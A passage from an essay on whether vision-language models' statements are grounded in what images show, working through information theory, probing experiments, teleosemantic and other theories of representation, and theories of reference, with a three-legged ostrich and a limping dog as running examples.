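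The last model is less accurate than the one that always answers "yes" but carries more information. In every 100 pictures it answers "yes" to 70, all of which contain a dog, and "no" to 30, of which 10 contain no dog. Each "no" leaves the listener with 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and each "yes" leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.92 ≈ 0.28 bits, so the answers have removed about 0.19 bits. On Dretske's definition, this model's "yes" carries the information that there is a dog, but its "no" doesn't carry the information that there isn't, and the average doesn't show this difference.

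More strangely, the always-wrong model's "no" carries the information that there is a dog. Dretske accepted consequences of this kind because he distinguished the information an utterance carries from its meaning. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words may carry the information that he speaks English, but they don't mean that he speaks English.

We also have to specify what the information is about. Suppose a model is asked whether pictures show a dog, and it answers "yes" to bright pictures and "no" to dark ones, where brightness is unrelated to whether there is a dog. The image fully determines each answer, so the answers carry information about the image, but none about whether it shows a dog. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses conditional mutual information to measure how much the image reduces uncertainty about the model's own next token. This measures how strongly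 the image affects the output, but it can be high even when the model is responding to the wrong thing.

A model's answers can carry information about the number of legs in a photograph even if the legs never affect them. A model might recognize the species and give its usual number of legs. If half the photographs show ordinary ostriches and half show ordinary dogs, its answers carry 1 bit about the number of legs, which is all there is to learn. They also carry this information by Dretske's definition, as long as altered animals aren't a relevant possibility, since it is no coincidence that ostriches have two legs. But when a coin toss decides between the ordinary ostrich and the three-legged one, as in the earlier example, the same model's answers carry 0 bits. In a similar example from Dretske, if Jimmy has a twin who might be the one walking in, you can't tell that Jimmy is home by seeing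 someone who looks like him.

An answer can therefore have informational grounding on one set of pictures and none on another, even if the model is the same. An edited pair is a stricter test because it holds the species fixed. It measures the information the answer carries about the legs beyond what the species already gives, or I(legs; M | Q, species).

### When training teaches a model to look

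Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used conditional mutual information to explain how a model can do well in training while ignoring its images. On each training example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Training tries to reduce the average loss,

L = E[−log p_model(A | Q, V)].

Their proposition gives the price of ignoring the image:

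1. Suppose that in some situation the right answer follows a distribution p, and the model predicts a distribution r. Its average loss is H(p) + KL(p‖r). The second term, KL(p‖r) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/r(a)], is never negative and is zero only if r = p. The best prediction is thus p itself, and the loss that remains is the entropy of p.
2. A model that uses everything can make a separate prediction for each combination of question and image. Its lowest possible average loss is H(A | Q, V).
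3. A model that ignores the image has to make the same prediction for every image that comes with a given question. The best it can do is to predict how often each answer is right for that question, which gives a loss of H(A | Q).
4. The difference between these losses is H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The best model that ignores images is therefore within I(A; V | Q) of the best possible loss. In the dog example, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss 0.47 bits per question higher than the best model that uses the image. If 99.9% of the pictures contained dogs, a model that always gave "yes" a probability of 0.999 would have a loss only 0.011 bits higher.

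Training should therefore teach a model to use the image when the question leaves the answer open, but give it little incentive to do so when the text almost determines the answer. More data of the same kind wouldn't change that incentive.

The argument also applies to a model that ignores only part of the image. Suppose a model uses the image only to identify the species. By the same steps, its best loss is H(A | Q, species), which exceeds the optimum by I(A; V | Q, species). For "How many legs does this animal have?", the image may be very informative, so training teaches the model to recognize animals. But if only one animal in a thousand shows an unusual number of legs, also looking at the legs reduces the average loss by about 0.01 bits per question. The loss on each exceptional picture would be large, around 10 bits, but such pictures would be rare. This is a plausible explanation of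 why models identify the ostrich and then don't count its legs.

The proposition shows only that the loss does little to rule out a model that ignores images. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that training will produce one. They suspect that training favors such a model because it starts from a language model that is already good at predicting text before it receives any images. The loss also doesn't constrain what a model does when the image is missing. In their experiments, adding blank and mismatched images to the training data made mirages much rarer.

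*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) gives some evidence about where the incentive lies. Lee and Hwang measured the loss of an older open model, LLaVA-1.5, on each token of its training answers, with the real image and with a blurred one. The real image reduced the loss by 6.08 for "black" and 5.10 for "standing", but by only 0.03 for "the". They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the 70% of image examples where the image helped most, and within those only on the tokens where it helped most. The rate of invented content on one benchmark fell from 71% to 63%. In a separate comparison, training on a random 70% of the examples raised the rate slightly, to 74%. On another benchmark, which asks whether particular objects are present, the selective training made almost no difference.

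Lee and Hwang's measure depends on how well a particular model predicts a particular answer, so it is not quite mutual information. It can be negative. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", it was 0.92 with a matching picture, 0.41 with a picture of a cat of another colour, and −0.52 with a picture of a dog.

### Information that a system can use

The definition of informational grounding includes inner states, but Shannon's measure is unhelpful there, because learning that a model's activations contain the information tells us very little. His theory includes the data-processing inequality, the rule that no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. The pixels of the edited ostrich therefore contain at least as much information about its legs as any layer of the model does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded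 in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a language model gives every sentence a different set of activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. In the same way, an encoder that gives the two ostriches even slightly different activations has kept the information about which is which.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading the signal. An encrypted message carries full information about an enemy's plans, in Shannon's sense, but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Let F be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. The reader's uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any method in F can achieve,

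H_F(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ F} E[−log f(Y | X)],

and the usable information is the reduction in that loss from having X:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y | no input) − H_F(Y | X).

If F contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited F, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose an inner state consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bird has a third leg exactly when the numbers differ. Together, the numbers carry 1 bit of information about the third leg. A linear classifier, which can only weight each number and add up the results, gets no usable information from them, because neither number is correlated with the third leg. A small neural network could recover the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the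 same gap for any state that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form.

A vision-language model's processing can make information in an image easier to extract. In *CueClash* (2026), a linear reader recovered the depth of objects better from a model's activations than from measurements of the flat picture, because the activations encoded depth more linearly.

### What a probe can show

A probe measures the information that one kind of reader can use. To build one for leg counts, a researcher runs the model on many pictures, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the count from them. The model itself stays the same. The researcher then tests the classifier on new pictures. If R is the recorded activation, Pimentel and colleagues show that

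I(A; R) ≥ H(A) − (average loss of the probe),

so a probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. A failed probe may mean only that the information is in a form it can't read. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

A probe's success is also hard to interpret. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret a probe that scores 87.8%. Always guessing the most common label might score just as well, and probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A powerful probe may also have memorized its training examples. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they assign labels at random so that only memorization can help. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its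 accuracy on the control task, and it tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones.

Many researchers therefore prefer simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Both can be right, because the best probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, while a simple one shows how much of it is easy to extract. Neither probe measures exactly how much the rest of a vision-language model can extract, which is what matters for that model.

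A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with its target. *Representation in large language models* describes probes trained to detect whether statements are true, which did poorly on negated statements and had probably learned some other feature that matched truth in the training examples. Similarly, a leg-count probe trained on ordinary animals could succeed by detecting the species. Pictures of animals with unusual numbers of legs would expose this, and *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a way to measure what a model's internal state adds beyond a baseline, which here could be the species. Another check is to substitute a different picture. *GeoPID* (2026) reports that a measure of answer information inside the model InternVL3-8B fell from 0.415 with the right image to 0.032 with another image from the same category of questions, so most of the measured information came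 from the particular picture.

Even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles, which it did with 100% accuracy. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the tokens of a single object more than 90% of the time, but replacing those tokens with ones from a picture with a different total didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total much less accurately, yet the same kind of swap could change the answer from 1 to 2. The network was small and the pictures were artificial, but the experiment shows that probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model's answer depends on the tokens being probed.

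The mismatch occurs in language models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and disabled different groups of features. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped up to 27% of the answers, while disabling those that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of vision-language models' errors occur even though the model has encoded the evidence for the right answer. They tried to allow for imperfect probes, and their estimates were 84% for a LLaVA model and 70% for a Qwen model, with lower bounds of 78% and 61%. If these estimates are roughly right, the relevant details of the picture had reached the model's inner states in most cases where these two models answered wrongly.

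### Error, and information that nothing reads

A common objection to explaining grounding by information alone is that it leaves no room for error. On Dretske's definition, something can carry the information that the ostrich has two legs only if the ostrich does have two legs. He thought that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The answer "two" about the edited ostrich therefore carries no information about its legs, rather than wrong information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, if representing something were the same as carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

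Switching to Shannon's measure doesn't help, because the model that is always wrong about dogs scores the same 0.47 bits as the one that is always right. To count the first model's "no" as an error, we need to know that "no" means there is no dog. We can't learn that from the correlation, which if anything suggests the opposite, since this model answers "no" exactly when there is a dog. Dretske agreed that beliefs need something more than information, and looked for it in the role that an inner state acquires during learning.

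Another objection is that information is everywhere, including in states that nothing reads. Dretske accepted this, writing that information exists "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it", as it does in tracks in the snow. But if any such state could ground a statement, almost every answer about a picture would be grounded, because the pixels carry the information. The definition of informational grounding therefore refers to an inner state *behind* the statement.

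Dretske also explained when information causes something. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe she has arrived, the information that she has arrived causes your belief. If any knock would have convinced you, that information doesn't cause your belief, even though you could hear the pattern. Likewise, information about the third leg is in the pixels, and perhaps in the model's middle layers, but it plays no part in the answer "two" if the neck and feathers alone produce that answer. Finding out whether they do requires editing the leg or swapping activations, because measuring the information in the picture or the layers would give the same result whether or not the model used it.

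## What makes an inner state represent what the image shows?

An inner state can represent something about a scene only if it can be wrong about it. If a state means whatever reliably activates it, it can never be wrong. Suppose a state in a vision-language model becomes active when the model receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a picture of a fox at dusk. We would naturally say that the state means "dog" and misrepresents the fox. But under this definition it means "dog or fox at dusk", so it represents the fox correctly. We could turn any other mistake into a correct representation by adding its cause to the meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

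The three-legged ostrich raises the same problem. Suppose that ordinary birds and the edited ostrich both activate a state that leads the model to answer "two". If the state means "this animal has two legs", it is wrong about the edited ostrich. If it means "this is a bird", it is right, and the error comes later, when the model goes from "bird" to "two". The answer is false either way, but in the second case the state doesn't represent the legs in the picture.

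### Fodor's test

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor observed that the link from foxes to the state depends on the link from dogs, but not the reverse. Foxes at dusk activate the state because they look like dogs, so if the model stopped responding to dogs, it would stop responding to such foxes too. But if it learned to recognize foxes, it could stop responding to them and still respond to dogs. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his account, a state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do.

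This is hard to test on people, but a researcher could test it on a model by training away one response and checking whether the other remains. The result would depend on the method. If she makes the model ignore snouts and fur, it will stop responding to both dogs and foxes, as Fodor expects. If she uses many pictures of both animals to train it to reject only the dogs, the state may then respond only to foxes. Fodor's theory needs the first method to be the right way to break the link, but it is hard to justify that choice without already assuming that the state means "dog".

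Fodor's test also seems to imply that the state means a pattern of pixels and not a dog. Dogs affect the model only through pixels, so if dog-like patterns of pixels stopped activating the state, dogs would stop activating it too. Fodor answered the human version of this problem by arguing that no particular pattern matters, because a dog can look different in endlessly many ways and people can always learn new signs of one. That reply helps less with a model whose weights no longer change, because the set of pixel arrays that activates its state, though enormous, is fixed.

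If the model relies on the neck and feathers, both two-legged and three-legged birds activate the state because they look like birds. On this account, the state then fairly clearly means something like "bird", and it represents the edited ostrich correctly.

### What a state is for

According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different forms, the meaning of a state depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is how past hearts kept animals alive. A failing heart still has this function, which is why we can call it failing. Similarly, a state has the function of indicating dogs if states of that type persisted because they indicated dogs. Such a state malfunctions when a fox activates it.

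A state with this function needn't be right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of detecting predators, where many false alarms make sense because missing a single predator could be fatal.

A frog snaps at flies, and also at small pellets that an experimenter moves past it. Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's inner state represents when it snaps. For Millikan, the state represents what had to be true for it to benefit the mechanisms that use it. Snapping helped past frogs only when there was food, so the state means "food" and misrepresents the pellet. For Neander, the state represents what evolution selected the frog's visual system to respond to. That is small, dark, moving things, so the state represents the pellet correctly.

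Their accounts seem to divide over the ostrich in the same way. In training, the answer "two" counted as correct when the animal had two legs. On Millikan's account, the state behind that answer plausibly means "two legs" and is wrong about the edited ostrich. But the model learned to respond to the neck and feathers, so on Neander's account the state means "bird" and is right. If every bird in the training pictures had two legs, the selection history doesn't obviously favour either reading. Fodor made a similar objection to teleosemantics in general. If all the small, dark, moving things around a pond are flies, evolution can't favour frogs that detect flies over frogs that detect small, dark, moving things.

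Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) argues that a state's content comes from a relation to the world that the system exploits in carrying out its tasks. To identify that content, we have to look at how the system succeeds. Suppose the model gets ordinary birds right by recognizing the bird and then recalling how many legs birds have. The first step works because one state correlates with the presence of birds, and the second works because a later state correlates with the number of legs. The earlier state then means "bird", which is true of the edited ostrich, while the later one means "two legs", which is false. Assigning content to each step suits a network with dozens of layers better than assigning a single meaning to the whole process. Researchers can also investigate which steps a model takes.

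*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models satisfy key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. If so, the choice of theory may matter less for whether a model represents anything than for what it represents, which is the harder question in the ostrich example.

### Why resemblance is too cheap

A system can also use a resemblance in structure, as people do with a map, whose points are arranged like the places they stand for. Inner states can resemble things in this way too. For example, a model's states for the counts from one to nine might lie in order along a line. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss several findings of this kind, including that a linear transformation from an image model's vectors to a language model's input is often enough to produce accurate captions.

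They deny that resemblance is enough for representation, because it is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made the underlying point in 1928. Take any nine inner states, and the numbers from one to nine, ordered by a relation R ("is smaller than"). Pair the states with the numbers in any way at all, and write f(a) for the number that goes with state a. Now define a relation R* between states:

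a R* b if and only if f(a) R f(b).

Each of the 9! = 362,880 ways of pairing the nine states with the nine numbers defines a relation under which the states have exactly the same structure as the numbers. The states could be matched to the nine floors of a building in the same way.

We can rule out most of these pairings by requiring a relation that affects the model's processing, such as the distance between its vectors. But nine states in a line would still resemble leg counts, floors and ages equally well, so something other than resemblance has to connect them to legs. Cojocariu makes a related point with an AI-generated picture of a cat that nobody could distinguish from a photograph. If resemblance were enough, the picture would be about a cat that doesn't exist.

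### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière combine information with selection. The published version of their paper (2026) keeps both conditions, and its argument that language models can meet them runs roughly as follows:

1. An inner state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.
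2. The states of a language model can carry information about the world, because the people who wrote its training text were responding to the world.
3. Some kinds of training select states for carrying this information.
4. Some of the model's states are therefore about the world, and so are the outputs that they help to cause.

The second step allows very indirect connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model is also connected to uranium indirectly, through the people whose writing it learned from.

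The third step is more controversial. A language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and it can fail at that only by predicting the wrong token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give a model further functions whose success depends on how the world is. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers from a model that already follows instructions, and rank them only by accuracy. Fine-tuning then makes the preferred answers more likely. The inner states that survive this process do so because they carry information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model may still get many facts wrong, but this function sets a standard by which those answers count as mistakes.

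Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough for grounding. There are many more descriptions than situations, so a network with limited capacity can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When Nanda and colleagues flipped a square in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has a fixed board and strict rules, and they expect this kind of grounding only in limited domains.

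In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states are about anything, since this "relatively marginal procedure" isn't what makes language models so capable. The reply is that whether a system's states have meaning is a separate matter from how capable it is, since some very simple animals have inner states that are about things.

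This seems a fair reply, but the account has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose a network's random starting weights happened to be exactly those of a fully trained model. This "Swamp LLM" would answer every question as the trained model does, but its states would represent nothing, because no training selected them. So no experiment on a finished network could by itself establish that its states represent anything, because we would also need to know how the network got its weights. In practice we know that developers trained it, but we often know little about the examples they used.

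### Would a camera help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. It isn't necessary if their argument about text-only models works. To show that it isn't sufficient, they use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They accept that CLIP's states carry information about the world, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions. But CLIP's training rewards only correct matches, and they see no standard of success beyond the matching.

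Coelho Mollo and Millière have softened this claim over time. In 2023, they wrote that models like CLIP "actually fail" to achieve referential grounding. In a June 2025 revision, they called it "doubtful" that such a model could achieve referential grounding through its pre-training. Their 2026 blog post doesn't mention CLIP, but it repeats the general claim about image input.

The softer version is more consistent with what they say about Othello-GPT. Captions mostly describe what is in the picture, so keeping track of dogs is an efficient way to match captions about dogs. If training to predict moves can select for states that track a board, training to match captions can presumably select for states that track dogs. An encoder's activations can also carry the leg count, as Vo and colleagues found, but if counting legs never helped the encoder match captions, those activations don't have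 the function of carrying it.

In their 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when a connector joins an image encoder to a language model, the combined model inherits whatever grounding the language model already had, and the connector adds none. This assumes that the language model stays frozen while the connector learns, and they give LLaVA as an example. But LLaVA's developers froze the language model only in the first stage of training and updated it in the second. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's own reasoning, training that rewards correct answers about pictures can select for states that carry information about those pictures. In their blog post, they similarly argue that some inner states in recent robot models persist because they help the models choose actions that work.

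Fine-tuning for accuracy thus adds a standard of correctness, but only for differences that matter in the training examples. If every bird in those examples has two legs, a state that tracks birds works as well as one that tracks legs, so we have little reason to say that training selected the state for tracking legs. Edited pairs can vary one feature without the other, so when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on such pairs, they may have changed what some of its states represent as well as improved its accuracy.

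### Borrowed standards

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts teleosemantics but disputes what training selects for. It argues that a language model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe rather than the world.

This could easily happen with pictures. If a rater glances at the edited ostrich and marks "two" as correct, training favours states that match the rater's mistaken belief. If raters always count carefully, their beliefs match the facts, and training doesn't favour states that represent "three legs" over states that represent "three legs according to the rater". But schoolchildren also learn mostly from people who mark their answers, and we don't conclude that they represent only their teachers' beliefs. Developers can also replace the rater with a program that draws birds with a known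 number of legs and rewards the model for the right count, so that nobody's belief about a particular bird would affect the reward.

Cojocariu also holds that a language model gets its connection to the world from its raters, but he sees a deeper problem. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals such as frogs, where the animal that represents the fly also goes hungry if it is wrong. The fly also controls the frog's state from moment to moment, so the detector stops firing when the fly goes away. By contrast, no fire affects what a language model's states encode about fire. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because there is no breathable air outside. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on new text.

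The point about control is a good argument against text-only models, but it has less force against vision-language models, which have the picture available when they answer. If editing the legs changes the state, the legs control the state through the picture, much as the fly controls the frog's detector. This connection may be missing for particular details, so each detail needs its own test.

Cojocariu wouldn't accept this as grounding either. He thinks adding a camera supplies more data but not the right way of learning, in which an organism with something at stake has one encounter after another from a particular place in the world. For him, grounding has to be achieved through experience, and he says that no evaluation in language could distinguish it from a sufficiently good mastery of language. That may be true of grounding in his sense, but we can hardly use that sense to compare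 the answers of two models, or of one model on two pictures, because it would rule all of them out for the same reason.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, questions whether we should look for a single link between a representation and a thing. We judge whether someone is talking about Paris by how they distinguish it from other cities, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls the structure behind these abilities a referential profile. In people, it includes memories, perceptions and feelings as well as descriptions. A language model can have at most a derivative version, formed when training turns traces of human practice into numerical relations across its weights and activations.

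What a model has learned about ostriches may be spread across several activations, so researchers may have to alter many at once. But a rich profile does not prevent the error in the ostrich case. Having two legs is surely part of the profile of "bird", and the better established that part is, the more strongly it biases the model toward the wrong answer about the edited picture.

### Does meaning need a mind?

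Some philosophers think that no arrangement of information and selection is enough to make a state represent something. On the phenomenal intentionality view, mental states are about things ultimately because of what it is like to be in them, so the states of a system without experience have no meaning of their own. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a related position in research on language models, that shared experience of the world makes utterances meaningful.

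Others appeal to the people who use a system. The words in a book have derived intentionality, meaning they are about things only because people use and interpret them that way. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words always need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. "Leg" can mean part of an ostrich, part of a table or a stage of a journey, depending on what the speaker had in mind. According to the paper, a language model has no such intentions, so its outputs mean nothing, however easily people can interpret them.

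A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post raised a similar doubt. The states of an industrial controller, such as one that keeps a boiler at the right temperature, also exist because they guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success there too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree that the controller's states have content. They already say that the brain's edge-detecting cells have content, though these cells don't understand anything about edges.

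These disagreements are partly about what counts as meaning. Something with only derived meaning can still be wrong. A fuel gauge means something only because people built it to show how much fuel there is, but it is wrong if it sticks at "full" while the tank empties. A model's state could be right or wrong about an ostrich's legs in the same way, by a standard that its developers or users set, and that is enough for representational grounding as defined here. If original meaning requires experience, and models have none, the standard is ours, not the model's. That might matter for whether to call a model dishonest, but it wouldn't change where researchers look for the error.

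### Harding's criteria

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the states that have the content, and help to predict what happens when someone alters them. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) offers criteria that researchers can test fairly directly. Harding wrote about language models, but the criteria apply equally well to models that take images. In outline, a state represents a property of the input if:

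1. the state carries information about the property,
2. the model uses that information in later processing, and
3. the state can misrepresent the property, so that tampering with it makes the model behave as if the input had a different value of the property.

To test whether a state represents the number of legs in a picture, a researcher would first choose which activations to examine, such as those in one layer at the image positions that cover the legs. She would then train a probe on pictures that include many altered animals and test it on species absent from the training pictures. If the probe succeeds, the state meets the first criterion.

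For the second, she would erase the count from the state, leaving the rest as intact as possible, and ask the model about the legs again. If the model was using the information, its answers about altered animals should get worse, while its answers about the colour of the bird should stay the same. As a control, she would erase an equally large but unrelated part of the state, since almost any damage might make a model worse at counting.

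The third criterion requires a more specific change. The researcher runs the model on the picture of the ordinary ostrich and alters the state until the probe reads "three" instead of "two". If the state represents the number of legs, the model should now wrongly answer "three". An answer of "seven" or nonsense would show only that she had disrupted the model. A sharp rise in the odds of "three" would count as evidence even if the model continued to answer "two".

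Follow-up questions can distinguish a state that represents three legs from one that merely makes the model say "three", which is a risk in the last layers. If the state represents three legs, then after the change the model should also say the bird has an odd number of legs and more legs than a person. It should still say the bird has two eyes. If it says the bird has three eyes, the state is more closely tied to the word "three" than to the number of legs.

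Suppose a model has answered "two" for the edited ostrich, and a researcher has examined one of its states with a probe that works well on other altered animals. The possible results suggest different explanations:

| Count the probe reads for the edited ostrich | Effect of changing that count in the state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The answer follows the change | The state misrepresents the legs |
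| Three | The odds shift, but the answer stays "two" | The state represents the legs correctly, but the prior outweighs it |
| Three | None | The state carries the information, but the model doesn't use it here |
| No clear count | None | The count is missing from this state, or is in a form that the probe can't read |

In the first two rows, the state represents the legs and the model's answer is still wrong. Anyone repairing the model would need to know which row applies, because better image processing might help in the first case but probably wouldn't in the second. The interpretation in the first row also depends on the probe's record with other altered animals, since without that record the state might just mean "bird".

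The criteria have limits. The Swamp LLM would meet every criterion, so anyone who thinks representation requires a history must add that as a separate one. The researcher also chooses the categories. A probe trained to sort activations into "two" and "three" will output one or the other even if the model divides up the scene in some other way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it quite possible that the contents of a model's states don't match human concepts.

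The criteria also don't fully remove the disjunction problem. Suppose the state also reads "three" for an ordinary ostrich standing in front of a thin fence post, and the model then answers "three". The experiments show that the state responds to the post and that the answer depends on the state. They can't show whether the state wrongly represents three legs or correctly represents three thin upright things. We can call it an error only by appealing to something outside the experiments, such as training in which the model would have lost reward for such a count, or the fact that the person asking wanted to know about legs.

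## What makes a statement about this particular thing in the picture?

A model can describe a scene correctly and still be wrong about the thing the user asked about. Suppose a photograph shows two nearly identical brown dogs, and the dog on the right is limping, with a front paw off the ground. "One of these dogs is limping" is a correct description. A user then draws an arrow to the dog on the left and asks whether it is hurt, and the model answers, "Yes, that dog is limping." The raised paw caused this answer, and the model may well have an inner state that represents the limp correctly. But the answer is false because "that dog" refers to the dog on the left.

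A researcher can separate the two abilities by varying both which dog limps and which dog the arrow points to. This gives four pictures, and the right answer is "yes" for the two in which the arrow points to the limping dog. A model that only checks for a limp somewhere in the picture answers "yes" to all four, so it is right half the time, and its answers carry no information about whether the dog the arrow points to is limping.

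### How names refer

The best-known modern theory of reference, which Saul Kripke developed in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), is about names. Kripke was arguing against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On his account, parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who use the name with other people, and so on. Someone far along this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other physicists.

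Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of a student called Luke, who reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and repeats it in a text message. Gödel actually proved this, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

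Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could be in Luke's position. It learns from strings of text, but the people who wrote them used names to refer to things. Whether the model's own names refer depends on whether it belongs to the community that passes those names on. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, partly because membership may require an intention to use words as others do.

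Kripke did require speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the chain of uses leading back to the emperor is broken. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that they don't need any, because the intention matters only for keeping later uses in line with earlier ones, and developers achieve the same thing by building models to apply words as their training texts do. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this needlessly controversial. He objects that a person can call a beach ball in front of them red, while a language model can't perceive the ball. Koch replied, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that names don't require perception, since the point of Kripke's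 theory is that speakers needn't be able to recognize what they name. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to the chains that link human speakers, but allows that its outputs can still be true or false.

Koch's conclusion seems right for ordinary cases. If the user says that the dog on the left is called Rex and the model writes "Rex is limping", the sentence is about Rex. But the name doesn't guarantee that the information came from Rex. The model may have based "limping" on the other dog, just as Luke's information about Peano was really about Gödel.

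### Why "that dog" needs more

The phrase "that dog" occurs countless times in a model's training text and refers to a different dog almost every time, so the text can't determine which dog the phrase refers to when the model uses it. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the "character" of such an expression, its fixed linguistic meaning, from its "content", which changes with the occasion. A model can learn the character of "that" from training, but the situation in which it uses the word has to determine which dog is meant.

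Kaplan also argued that the referent's appearance doesn't determine what someone has said. He imagines pointing at Paul and saying, "He now lives in Princeton, New Jersey." The statement is about Paul, and its truth depends on where Paul lives, whatever he looks like. If Paul and Charles had disguised themselves as each other and changed places, Kaplan would have pointed at Charles and made a different statement.

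Suppose, similarly, that the two dogs had changed places before someone took the photograph. If they were alike enough, every pixel would be the same, and so would every activation in the model. Yet "that dog", with the arrow on the left, would refer to the other dog. The model's internal state alone therefore can't determine which animal the words are about. A state swap could show which part of the picture the model has selected, but that part depicts one dog rather than its double because that dog was the one the camera recorded there.

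Philosophers disagree about what determines which thing a phrase like "that dog" refers to. Kaplan first said that the speaker's pointing does. He later said that the speaker's intention to point at something they perceive does, and that the gesture only makes this intention visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indexicals* describes several rival views. Colin McGinn holds that "that dog" refers to the first dog on the line extending from the speaker's finger. Howard Wettstein holds that it refers to whatever a competent and attentive listener would reasonably take the speaker's cues to indicate. Some philosophers suspect that no single rule covers every case.

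McGinn's and Wettstein's accounts are easier to apply to a model because they don't require it to have intentions. In the example, the user points with an arrow, and the model's "that dog" refers back to what the user pointed at, much as "he" refers back to "Johnny" in an earlier sentence. If the user had only asked for a description and the model had replied, "That dog is limping", an attentive reader would look for the dog with its paw up and take the sentence to be about that one, which would make the same words true.

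Models often fail to follow such cues. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave open models the transcripts of a game in which one person describes one of three coloured items and another has to find it. With plain patches of colour, the best model found the correct item 87.5% of the time, close to the human score of 90.0%. With three-by-three grids of colours, it scored 66.5% and people scored 92.7%. In one round, the description was "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue". The target was the grid on the left, but all eight models in that comparison chose the grid on the right. They had apparently taken "right" to mean the position of the grid, when it meant a position within the grid.

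### Keeping hold of one thing

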